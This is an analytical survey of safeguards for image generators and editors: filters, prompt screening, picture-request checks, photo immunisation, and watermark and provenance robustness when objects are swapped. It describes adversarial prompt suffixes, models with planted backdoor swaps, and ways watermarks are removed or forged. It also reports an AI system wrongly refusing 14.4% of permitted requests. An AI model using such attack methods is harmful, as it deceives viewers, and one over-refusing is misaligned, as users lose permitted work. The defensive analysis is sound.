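Making filters stricter usually means refusing more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an automated test of an earlier image generator, built from thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get around its safeguards. With filters on prompts and pictures, the system avoided unsafe output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised these rates to 97.1% and 14.4%. Ordinary users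 should get fewer wrong refusals than the testers did, because their requests are less likely to resemble an attack.

### When only the context makes it harmful

A content filter may miss an edit to a news photograph that replaces a mechanic's wrench with a pistol. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and a picture of a man holding a pistol may show none of these. OpenAI's category that mentions weapons applies only to text, as does Google's "dangerous content" category. A ban on all pictures of pistols would catch the edit, but it would also block film posters and museum catalogues.

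Imagen customers can ask for a "Firearms & Weapons" score, but Google Cloud warns that it does not filter on every attribute it scores. In Google's sample response, the prompt has scores for twelve attributes, including firearms, while the image has scores only for pornography and violence.

OpenAI's joint check of picture and instruction suits this case better because it can link the instruction "replace the wrench with a pistol" to a photograph of a real person. It still cannot determine whether the user will publish the result as news or use it in a lesson on photo manipulation. OpenAI does not report how often this check catches misleading edits. Its results may include some of them under "political" or "other", but neither category has a separate figure for replaced objects.

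A filter has more information when a request is based on a false news story, because the prompt contains the false claim. Even so, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 such claims and concluded that concerns about misleading pictures seemed justified. AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them* summarises a Brennan Center study in which chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence for them. The summary does not report how often this happened.

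Companies therefore also rely on rules. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid using its editor to deceive people, and warn that an input may break the rules even if the automatic filter allows it. Midjourney can suspend an account for such deception, but someone has to discover it first.

### Screening and rewriting prompts

A service can look for signs of tampering instead of forbidden content. In 2023, Shahgir and colleagues knew of no defence for image generators against attacks aimed at permitted content.

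One option is to flag unnatural wording, since few people would write "a photo of car rwby migration reed mone". The service could measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to the i-th word given the words before it. If each word of a normal five-word prompt has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Adding four words with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 each raises it to about 215.

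This would probably cause many false alarms, because people often write image prompts as lists of names, styles and camera settings. None of the studies described here measures the false alarm rate. The screen would also miss triggers such as "beautiful cat" and fluent suffixes written by a language model. A keyword detector like the one Zhang and colleagues used does not depend on fluency, but the service would have to know the target in advance.

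Rewriting the prompt can keep odd words from reaching the image model. OpenAI's image generation tool rewrites prompts automatically. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf, and the rewritten prompt puts it on the otter.

A rewriting model interprets the prompt, so it might drop a meaningless suffix, but it might also turn a hint such as "terriers" into a clear request for a dog. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can also use information from web searches, so text written by strangers could influence the picture too. OpenAI's tool returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, so testers can check whether the prompt still names the source object and whether it now mentions the target.

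### Comparing the picture with the request

The most direct check is to ask a vision-language model whether the picture matches the request. BlackMirror, from Li, Xu and colleagues, makes a similar comparison to find backdoors, and a service could run a simpler version on every picture. For an editing model, the service could also list the objects in the uploaded photograph and check that the ones the user didn't ask to change are still there.

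The check works only when the picture differs from what the user wanted, so it helps when the user is the victim but not when the user requested the picture to deceive others.

| Situation | Picture matches the user's request? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone added a suffix to the user's prompt | No | Yes |
| The model has a planted swap | No | Yes |
| A hidden logo makes an editor draw a Mercedes for "add a car" | Yes | No |
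| A seller replaces the boiler in a photograph of a house | Yes | No |

The service has to compare the picture with the request as it was before anyone altered it. If it uses "a photo of knife" plus a suffix containing "terriers", a picture of a dog partly matches. Using the rewritten prompt is also risky, because a mistake in the rewriting would affect both the picture and the check.

The service should therefore save what the user typed before any other program changes it. This is not enough if the user pasted in a prompt that already contained the suffix, because the service never had a clean version. In that case, the service could show the user a short list of the objects it is about to draw and ask for confirmation.

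Vision-language models make mistakes in this comparison. In Shahgir and colleagues' check of automatic judges, InstructBLIP misjudged about 14% of pictures and LLaVA-1.5 about 17%. Human judges also disagreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.66 and 0.78 for each pair. Newer models do better, but a service that checks millions of pictures needs a very low error rate.

### False alarms at scale

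Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many alarms such a service would handle. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their detector failed to find the requested object in 92.0% of pictures made with a suffix and 1.6% of those made without one. Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day, 100 of them from altered prompts, and raises an alarm whenever the requested object is missing. After each alarm, it could make a second picture with a new seed and keep the alarm only if the object is missing again.

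| Rule | Altered prompts flagged | Normal prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing once | 92 | About 16,000 | 1 in 175 |
| Object missing twice | About 85 | About 256 | 1 in 4 |

The second rule adds only about 16,000 pictures to the day's million. This estimate assumes the two pictures fail independently, which is too optimistic because a model that can't draw an unusual object will probably fail both times. The rates also come from simple prompts like "a photo of bird", and requests for several objects would cause more false alarms.

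A false alarm matters less here than in a content filter, where it blocks a permitted request. The service can still show the picture, note that the dog seems to be missing, and let the user decide.

### Blocking some edits and allowing others

A company's filters do not protect a photograph from someone who edits it with an open model on their own computer. Immunisation can protect it, but most methods also spoil harmless edits. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) aims to block only harmful edits.

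Their method relies on the fact that many harmful instructions consist of a harmless request with a harmful addition, such as a new background plus gore. TarPro adds a faint disturbance to the photograph to make the editor ignore the addition. It has two goals:

edit(protected photo, harmless + harmful) ≈ edit(original photo, harmless)

edit(protected photo, harmless) ≈ edit(original photo, harmless)

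Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of each line and gives the first goal ten times the weight of the second. A neural network creates the disturbance from the photograph, within the same limit on colour changes that SPIN uses.

Shen and colleagues trained the protection with 10 harmless and 30 harmful prompts, then tested it with other prompts on computer-generated portraits. They used an automatic classifier to count the edits that showed nudity, gore or violence. For ordinary edits, they compared the results from protected and unprotected pictures using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical.

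| Editor | Forbidden content, no protection | With PhotoGuard | With TarPro | Ordinary edits, PhotoGuard | Ordinary edits, TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.3% | 33.6% | 9.9% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| MagicBrush | 51.4% | 48.0% | 9.5% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| HQ-Edit | 47.4% | 85.3% | 11.1% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

About one harmful instruction in ten still worked, and on HQ-Edit the protection also changed ordinary edits noticeably. Most of the benefit came from the first goal. When Shen and colleagues trained only for the second goal on HQ-Edit, 42.9% of the edits from harmful prompts still showed forbidden content. Adding the first goal cut this to 12.3%, and using the neural network to create the disturbance cut it only slightly further. The protection still worked after JPEG compression and cropping.

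TarPro would need changes to stop an object substitution. In "replace the wrench with a pistol", the whole instruction is the unwanted change, so the editor has no harmless part to carry out. An owner could train the disturbance so that the editor returns the photograph unchanged, but would have to choose in advance which swaps to block and have access to the editor's weights. Shen and colleagues did not test this.

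## Whether watermarks and provenance records hold up when an object is replaced

A seller might edit a photograph to replace an old boiler with a new one. If the edit destroys the photograph's watermark, nobody can use the mark to show where the photograph came from. If the watermark survives, it still correctly identifies the photograph's origin, but a buyer who checks it may take it as proof that the new boiler is real.

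A watermark can fail by surviving an object swap or by breaking when a website shrinks the picture. Preventing one failure tends to make the other more likely, because both depend on how much change the mark tolerates.

### Where each kind of mark sits

A pixel watermark encodes a message, often 100 bits long, in small colour changes that a matching decoder can read. VINE and TrustMark work this way and can mark any picture, including a camera photograph. An editor that redraws the picture may overwrite these changes, so losing the watermark is the more likely failure.

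Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermark a picture by putting a secret pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern. The pattern doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it could survive when an edit replaces a dog with a cat. This method works only for generated pictures, because a photograph has no starting noise.

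Other watermarks depend on the picture's meaning. SEAL (2025), for example, derives part of the noise pattern from a description of the picture. If replacing an object changes the description, the pattern should no longer match. The watermark is meant to fail in this case, because the failure shows that the content has changed. A swap that barely changes the description may go undetected.

A provenance record is separate from the pixels. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. A camera or editor that supports C2PA writes down what it did, adds a hash (a checksum of the file's contents), and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed even one pixel since then without signing a new record, the hashes won't match.

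| Kind of mark | Works on photographs | Likelier failure after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| In the pixels | Yes | The mark disappears |
| In the starting noise | No | The mark survives and seems to confirm the new content |
| Tied to meaning | Depends on the method | The mark survives a small swap, or breaks after a harmless edit |
| Signed record | Yes | The record gets separated from the picture, or doesn't name the change |

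### How often an edit removes the mark

A decoder always returns a message, even from an unmarked picture, where about half the bits match by chance. The detector therefore needs a threshold. For a 100-bit message, the chance that at least k random bits match is

P(at least k) = Σ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from i = k to 100

This probability first falls below 1% at k = 63. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, count a mark as detected if at least 63 of its 100 bits are correct. For SleeperMark, which stores 48 bits in generated pictures, they require 33 correct bits.

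They marked pictures with VINE, TrustMark or SleeperMark and edited them with FLUX.1 Kontext:

| Pictures | Examples of the edits | Marks still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | A tatami room, a royal palace bedroom | 16.1–23.9% |
| Churches | A modern skyscraper, a medieval castle | 33.9–42.2% |
| COCO, a set of everyday scenes | A watercolour style, a night scene, an added balloon | 60.6–75.0% |

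The ranges cover the three watermarks. Each rate comes from only 30 test pictures, edited more than once, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Few of these edits are object substitutions. Most bedroom edits redecorate the whole room, and the COCO edits change the style or lighting, recolour an object or add something small. Turning a church into a skyscraper comes closest, but the church fills much of the picture. An edit confined to a boiler in the corner of a kitchen might leave more of the watermark intact.

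Ordinary processing damaged the marks much less. After JPEG compression at quality 50, Wu and colleagues could still detect at least 98.9% of the marks in unedited pictures. Every mark also remained detectable after they passed the pictures through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder without editing them. These results suggest that the redrawing caused most of the damage, although FLUX.1 Kontext has a different encoder and decoder.

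Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, report what look like much better results. They used the older InstructPix2Pix to make four kinds of edit, including changes to content, and measured the share of message bits that the decoder read correctly:

| Watermark | Content edits | Style edits | Cropping and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.539 |
| VINE | 0.945 | 0.850 | 0.504 |
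| TrustMark | 0.899 | 0.859 | 1.000 |
| WAM | 0.894 | 0.733 | 1.000 |

The choice of editor explains part of the difference between the two studies. Wu and colleagues found that at least 95% of marks survived DiffusionCLIP, an older editor that needs separate training for each kind of change. Survival varied more in their tests of InstructPix2Pix, where every VINE and SleeperMark mark in the bedroom pictures survived, but only 10% of TrustMark's marks in the church pictures did. The size of the edit probably matters as well, since turning a church into a factory leaves little of the original building.

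The two studies also measure different things. A bit accuracy of 0.5 is what guessing gives, and an average well above 0.63 can include many pictures whose marks are undetectable. For VINE on COCO pictures, Wu and colleagues report an average bit accuracy of 0.810 but a detection rate of only 65%. Suppose that 65% of the pictures kept 98% of their bits and the rest kept nothing, so that half their bits matched by chance:

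0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.812

That nearly equals the reported average, even though the mark is gone from a third of the pictures. A tester who reads "81% accuracy" therefore also needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Cropping a picture can damage its watermark more than replacing an object does. VINE's accuracy stayed at 0.945 after content edits but fell to chance after Tang and Bharati cropped and resized the picture. A forger who crops an edited photograph may therefore remove such a watermark unintentionally. Tang and Bharati also chained up to four edits and found that watermarks weakened gradually, so testing only one edit overstates how long a watermark will last.

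### Why a better decoder doesn't help

If the edited picture still contained a distorted form of the mark, a decoder trained on edited pictures should learn to read it. Wu and colleagues tested this by retraining the TrustMark decoder on up to 3,200 FLUX.1 Kontext edits of bedrooms. The original decoder detected 16.7% of the marks in this test, and the retrained one detected 15.0%. Retraining reduced the error on the training pictures but barely helped on new ones, so the decoder had memorised examples instead of learning a general rule.

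They explain this with a result from information theory. If an edited picture retains I bits of information about a random message of B bits, the chance of getting at least one bit wrong is

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / B

For instance, if only 20 bits of information about a 100-bit message survive, any decoder will fail to recover the full message at least 79% of the time. This limit doesn't rule out detection, which needs fewer correct bits than full recovery. The failed retraining is better evidence that most of the signal is gone.

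### Training the editor to keep the mark

Wu and colleagues therefore change the editor. Their method, SafeMark, fine-tunes it to minimise

L = λ₁ · |new edit − original editor's edit| + λ₂ · max(0, τ − accuracy)

The first loss term keeps the result close to what the unmodified editor would have drawn. The second penalises the editor if the decoder can't read the watermark, and measures accuracy on a smooth scale so that training can improve it gradually. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the fine-tuning affects only the last six of 28 denoising steps, when the layout is already settled. In an early version that fine-tuned all 28 steps, the editor no longer carried out some of the requested edits.

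SafeMark raised detection to between 97.8% and 100%, and the edited pictures still matched the editing instructions about as well as before. It sometimes softened fine textures such as brush strokes.

An editor could also reach 100% by stamping the same message on everything, so Wu and colleagues ran two controls. The detector found a mark in at most 1.1% of unmarked pictures after they were edited. When the input pictures carried random messages that the editor had never seen, the decoder read 92% to 99% of the bits correctly. The editor was therefore passing on the mark already in each picture.

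SafeMark makes a watermark almost certain to survive editing. If a SafeMark editor replaces a boiler in a photograph, the altered picture will still carry the photographer's mark, even though it no longer shows what they photographed. Wu and colleagues point out that SafeMark also preserved marks that someone had imitated without access to the official encoder. SafeMark helps only if whoever runs the editor installs it, and a forger running an open model on their own computer has no reason to.

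### When the mark outlives the content

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection*, tested whether altered pictures still pass as genuine. They changed details while keeping the main subject, and counted how many altered pictures the detector still accepted. They compared their method with an earlier one that redraws the picture without keeping the new content close to the old:

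| Watermark | Earlier method | Coherent small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND | 100% | 100% |
| SEAL | 7% | 81% |

Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND all put the watermark in the starting noise without tying it to the image's content. Each accepted every altered image, even when the content had changed completely. SEAL rejected most images with large changes, as intended, but accepted most with small ones.

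SEAL's detector counts the noise patches that match the pattern expected from the picture's description, and accepts a picture with more than 12 matches. Gao and colleagues report that SEAL accepted 81% of their altered pictures, with an average of 134.8 matches and a minimum of 72. These counts presumably come from the successful cases only, because SEAL would have accepted every picture if all of them had at least 72 matches.

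This test kept the subject the same, so it is closer to replacing something secondary, such as the wrench in a mechanic's hand, and does not test replacing the main object. A description of the picture might still begin with "a mechanic in a workshop" after the wrench is replaced, so a mark tied to the overall meaning could miss the detail that makes the picture misleading.

Other tests give less uniform results for marks in the starting noise. In *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made new pictures that carried a mark taken from an existing picture. The detector correctly rejected 79% of the new pictures with Tree-Ring marks but fewer than 3% of those with Gaussian Shading marks. Tree-Ring's rates are hard to compare across the two studies because they used different models and thresholds, but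 both studies show that a noise mark can end up on content the mark's owner never made.

### Making the mark depend on what the picture shows

Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, present a mark that changes neither the pixels nor the noise. The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt, and a secret rule chooses which one the user receives:

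1. An encoder turns each candidate picture into an embedding.
2. A hash function shortens the embedding to a code of, for example, 8 bits. Pictures with similar content should get the same code.
3. A secret key assigns each code a score between 0 and 1.
4. The program returns a picture with a high-scoring code, with a correction for codes that several candidates share.

To check a picture later, the detector calculates its code and looks up the score. Unmarked pictures have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 wrongly flags about 20% of them. If a marked picture is the highest-scoring of eight candidates with different codes, its score exceeds 0.8 with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The measured rate was 64% in a version with 4-bit codes. There are only 16 such codes, so candidates often share one.

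If someone replaces the dog with a cat and the code changes, the new code's score is unrelated to the earlier choice. The detector will then flag the picture about 20% of the time, as it would an unmarked one. A detection rate near 20% after a swap would therefore mean that the signal is gone, not that a fifth of the marks survived. The right control is to make the same edits to unmarked pictures, as Yossef and colleagues do in a test that replaces the main subject, scene or action.

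They also made 80 localised edits with an image-editing model. These changed an attribute, cleaned up the background, inserted an object or moved the viewpoint. With every detector set to a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share still detected was:

| Watermark | Detected after a localised edit |
|---|---|
| Selection from 16 candidates | 70.0% |
| Selection from 32 candidates | 66.2% |
| Tree-Ring | 60.0% |
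| Gaussian Shading | 37.5% |
| SEAL | 10.0% |

SEAL's rate is below the 20% expected by chance, so its signal was no longer useful. Gao and colleagues got 81%, but they designed their changes to keep the mark, while Yossef and colleagues used ordinary edits. SEAL's mark can therefore disappear when an honest user cleans up a background and survive when someone deliberately alters a detail.

The encoder determines which changes break the mark. Yossef and colleagues tried one encoder that records style and another that records depth, the distance of each part of the scene from the camera. After edits such as turning a photograph into a watercolour, the style-based mark kept 25% to 37% of its initial detections and the depth-based mark kept 86% to 94%. After cropping, shifting or flipping, the style-based mark kept 56% to 90% and the depth-based mark only about a quarter. Neither encoder suits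 a test for substitution, because a cat that replaces a dog and fills the same outline would barely change the depth and could have exactly the same style. An encoder for this purpose would have to recognise the objects and ignore most other changes.

The method is also too weak to settle a dispute about one picture, because choosing among N unaltered candidates can never give a detection rate above N times the false-alarm rate. With 32 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would find at most 32% of marked pictures. Yossef and colleagues intend it mainly for groups of pictures from one source, such as a social media account. When the detector used ten pictures at a time, with 32 candidates for each picture and a false-alarm rate of 20%, detection was essentially perfect.

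In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026), the generator sets the watermark's position in the noise and the denoising step at which it is added according to the kind of picture being made. The detector infers the same settings from the finished picture. This makes it harder to copy a mark onto unrelated content, but a large enough swap could make the detector check the wrong place.

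### Showing where the picture changed

A watermark is more useful if it can show where an object was replaced. EditGuard hides a known pattern across the whole picture, along with a message identifying the owner. Someone has probably changed the picture wherever the recovered pattern is damaged.

PAI, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, looks for changes in the starting noise. The service combines a user's secret key with a number based on the time to produce the noise, and the key also slightly steers the first five denoising steps. To check a picture, the service uses the key to run the process backwards and calculates

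difference = recovered noise − expected noise

A small overall difference confirms the owner. The reversal is never exact, so PAI subtracts the average difference found in ordinary pictures. The regions that still stand out were probably changed.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of alteration. The F1 score here measures how well the marked region matches the region that really changed, with 100 as a perfect match:

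| Alteration | Owner confirmed, EditGuard | Owner confirmed, PAI | F1 for location, EditGuard | F1 for location, PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted sticker | 99.0% | 100% | 86 | 66 |
| Face swap | 99.2% | 100% | 85 | 85 |
| Hair or expression redrawn | 0.1% | 100% | 34 | 80 |
| InstructPix2Pix edit | 1.8% | 100% | 22 | 59 |

EditGuard does well when most of the original pixels remain. It located pasted stickers, a crude way to add an object, better than PAI did. But it failed almost completely when a diffusion model redrew the picture, which is how a modern editor would replace an object. None of the four tests replaced one named object with another.

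The location scores for InstructPix2Pix are approximate for both methods. That editor can change any part of the picture, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate which region was edited by comparing pixels before and after the edit.

PAI confirmed the owner of every altered picture, but its accuracy in detecting the alterations was only 73% for redrawn hair and expressions and 85.6% for InstructPix2Pix edits. A service that showed only the ownership result would confirm who owned these pictures without showing that they had been altered. The service should report ownership and alteration separately, and say that the alteration check can miss changes.

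PAI works only on images generated by a service that has installed it, so it can show where someone changed a generated advertisement but can't protect a photograph of a real kitchen.

### Storing a summary of the original

Kim, Baek and Park (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, use the watermark's message to describe the original picture. They train a network to compress the picture's CLIP embedding from 512 numbers to 100, then keep only the sign of each, so that (0.7, −1.2, 0.1) becomes 1, 0, 1. They use VINE to hide the resulting 100 bits in the picture.

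After an edit, the decoder reads the bits and a second network rebuilds an approximate embedding of the original. Comparing this with the edited picture's embedding shows how much the meaning has changed and in what direction. The method works on photographs, and the checker doesn't need a copy of the original.

The summary loses detail even without an edit. The rebuilt embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals. Kim and colleagues then flipped bits at random to imitate damage from an editor, after training the network to tolerate some errors:

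| Wrong bits out of 100 | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.819 |
| 20 | 0.783 |
| 30 | 0.717 |

They consider 5 to 30 wrong bits realistic for InstructPix2Pix and expect stronger editors to cause more. Wu and colleagues' results support this. VINE's bit accuracy was 0.599 after FLUX.1 Kontext edits of bedrooms, or about 40 wrong bits on average. In the pictures where the mark disappeared, nearly half the bits would be wrong, and the rebuilt summary would be meaningless.

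Kim and colleagues trace one InstructPix2Pix edit that added violent content. On their measure, the watermark alone moved the picture by 1.98 units, and the edit moved it by 4.65, towards the region for violent pictures. A classifier still labelled the picture as normal, so the direction of the change gave an earlier warning than the classifier.

The detector has only three categories: normal, violent and sexual. Replacing a dog with a cat would probably move the embedding in a direction that doesn't help identify the swap. A tester could instead compare the rebuilt embedding with CLIP embeddings for "a dog" and "a cat". None of the studies described here tried this, and a 100-bit summary may be too coarse to distinguish two animals on the same beach.

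### What a provenance flag tells the viewer

A C2PA record can describe an edit in words, which most watermarks can't. If the seller's editing software supports the standard, it can sign a new record that refers to the original photograph and lists the changes. However, the entry may show only that someone edited the picture, without mentioning a boiler. The signature proves who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete.

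Provenance records are also easy to lose. Many websites remove them when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot never contains them. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that someone replaced an object.

The large AI companies use both watermarks and provenance records. Google began marking pictures from its own models with SynthID, an invisible watermark, in 2023, and OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its pictures in 2024. In November 2025, Google began letting Gemini app users upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it.

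A "made or edited" flag can apply to an invented scene, a real photograph with better lighting, or a real photograph in which the boiler has been replaced. Such a flag on the Auckland police's picture of the bass guitar would have been correct, but viewers could not have learned from it that the maker's logo might be wrong. A picture without a flag may still have been generated or edited, because not every generator or editor adds a mark.

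### Using a mark that survives together with one that breaks

A photographer can combine a watermark meant to survive editing with a signed record that any change invalidates. Each covers a failure of the other:

| Watermark | Signed record | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Valid | The picture comes from this source and nobody has changed it since signing |
| Found | Missing or invalid | The picture comes from this source, but someone may have changed it |
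| Missing | Missing or invalid | The picture never had a mark, or an edit removed it |
| Missing | Valid | The owner signed it without a watermark, or the watermark check failed |

The second row includes both the replaced boiler and a harmless resize, so the combination is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that an object was replaced. A watermark tied to the image's meaning could help distinguish the two if it survived resizing and broke after a swap, but none of the watermarks described here does both reliably.

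A better use of the surviving watermark is to find the original. C2PA allows a watermark to carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the provenance record, even after a website has removed the record from the file. If the owner has also stored the original photograph, a buyer can compare the two pictures and see the old boiler. This works only if the owner is willing to publish the original and the edit has not removed the identifier.

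A tester who wants to know how a particular mark behaves can use the same pictures and seeds in five conditions:

| Picture | Treatment | What the detection rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | None | How well the detector works at best |
| Marked | Resized and compressed | Loss from ordinary sharing |
| Marked | Edited without changing any object, such as a small lighting change | Loss caused by the editor itself |
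| Marked | One object replaced | Loss or survival after a swap |
| Unmarked | The same object replaced | False alarms |

The tester should count only edits that meet all three conditions for a substitution, since a mark may survive only because the edit failed. For a mark meant to survive, the fourth rate should be close to the first. For a mark meant to expose a swap, the fourth should be close to the fifth, while the second and third stay high. If the third rate is already as low as the fourth, the editor is affecting the mark regardless of the swap, so the mark can't be used to tell whether the object was replaced.
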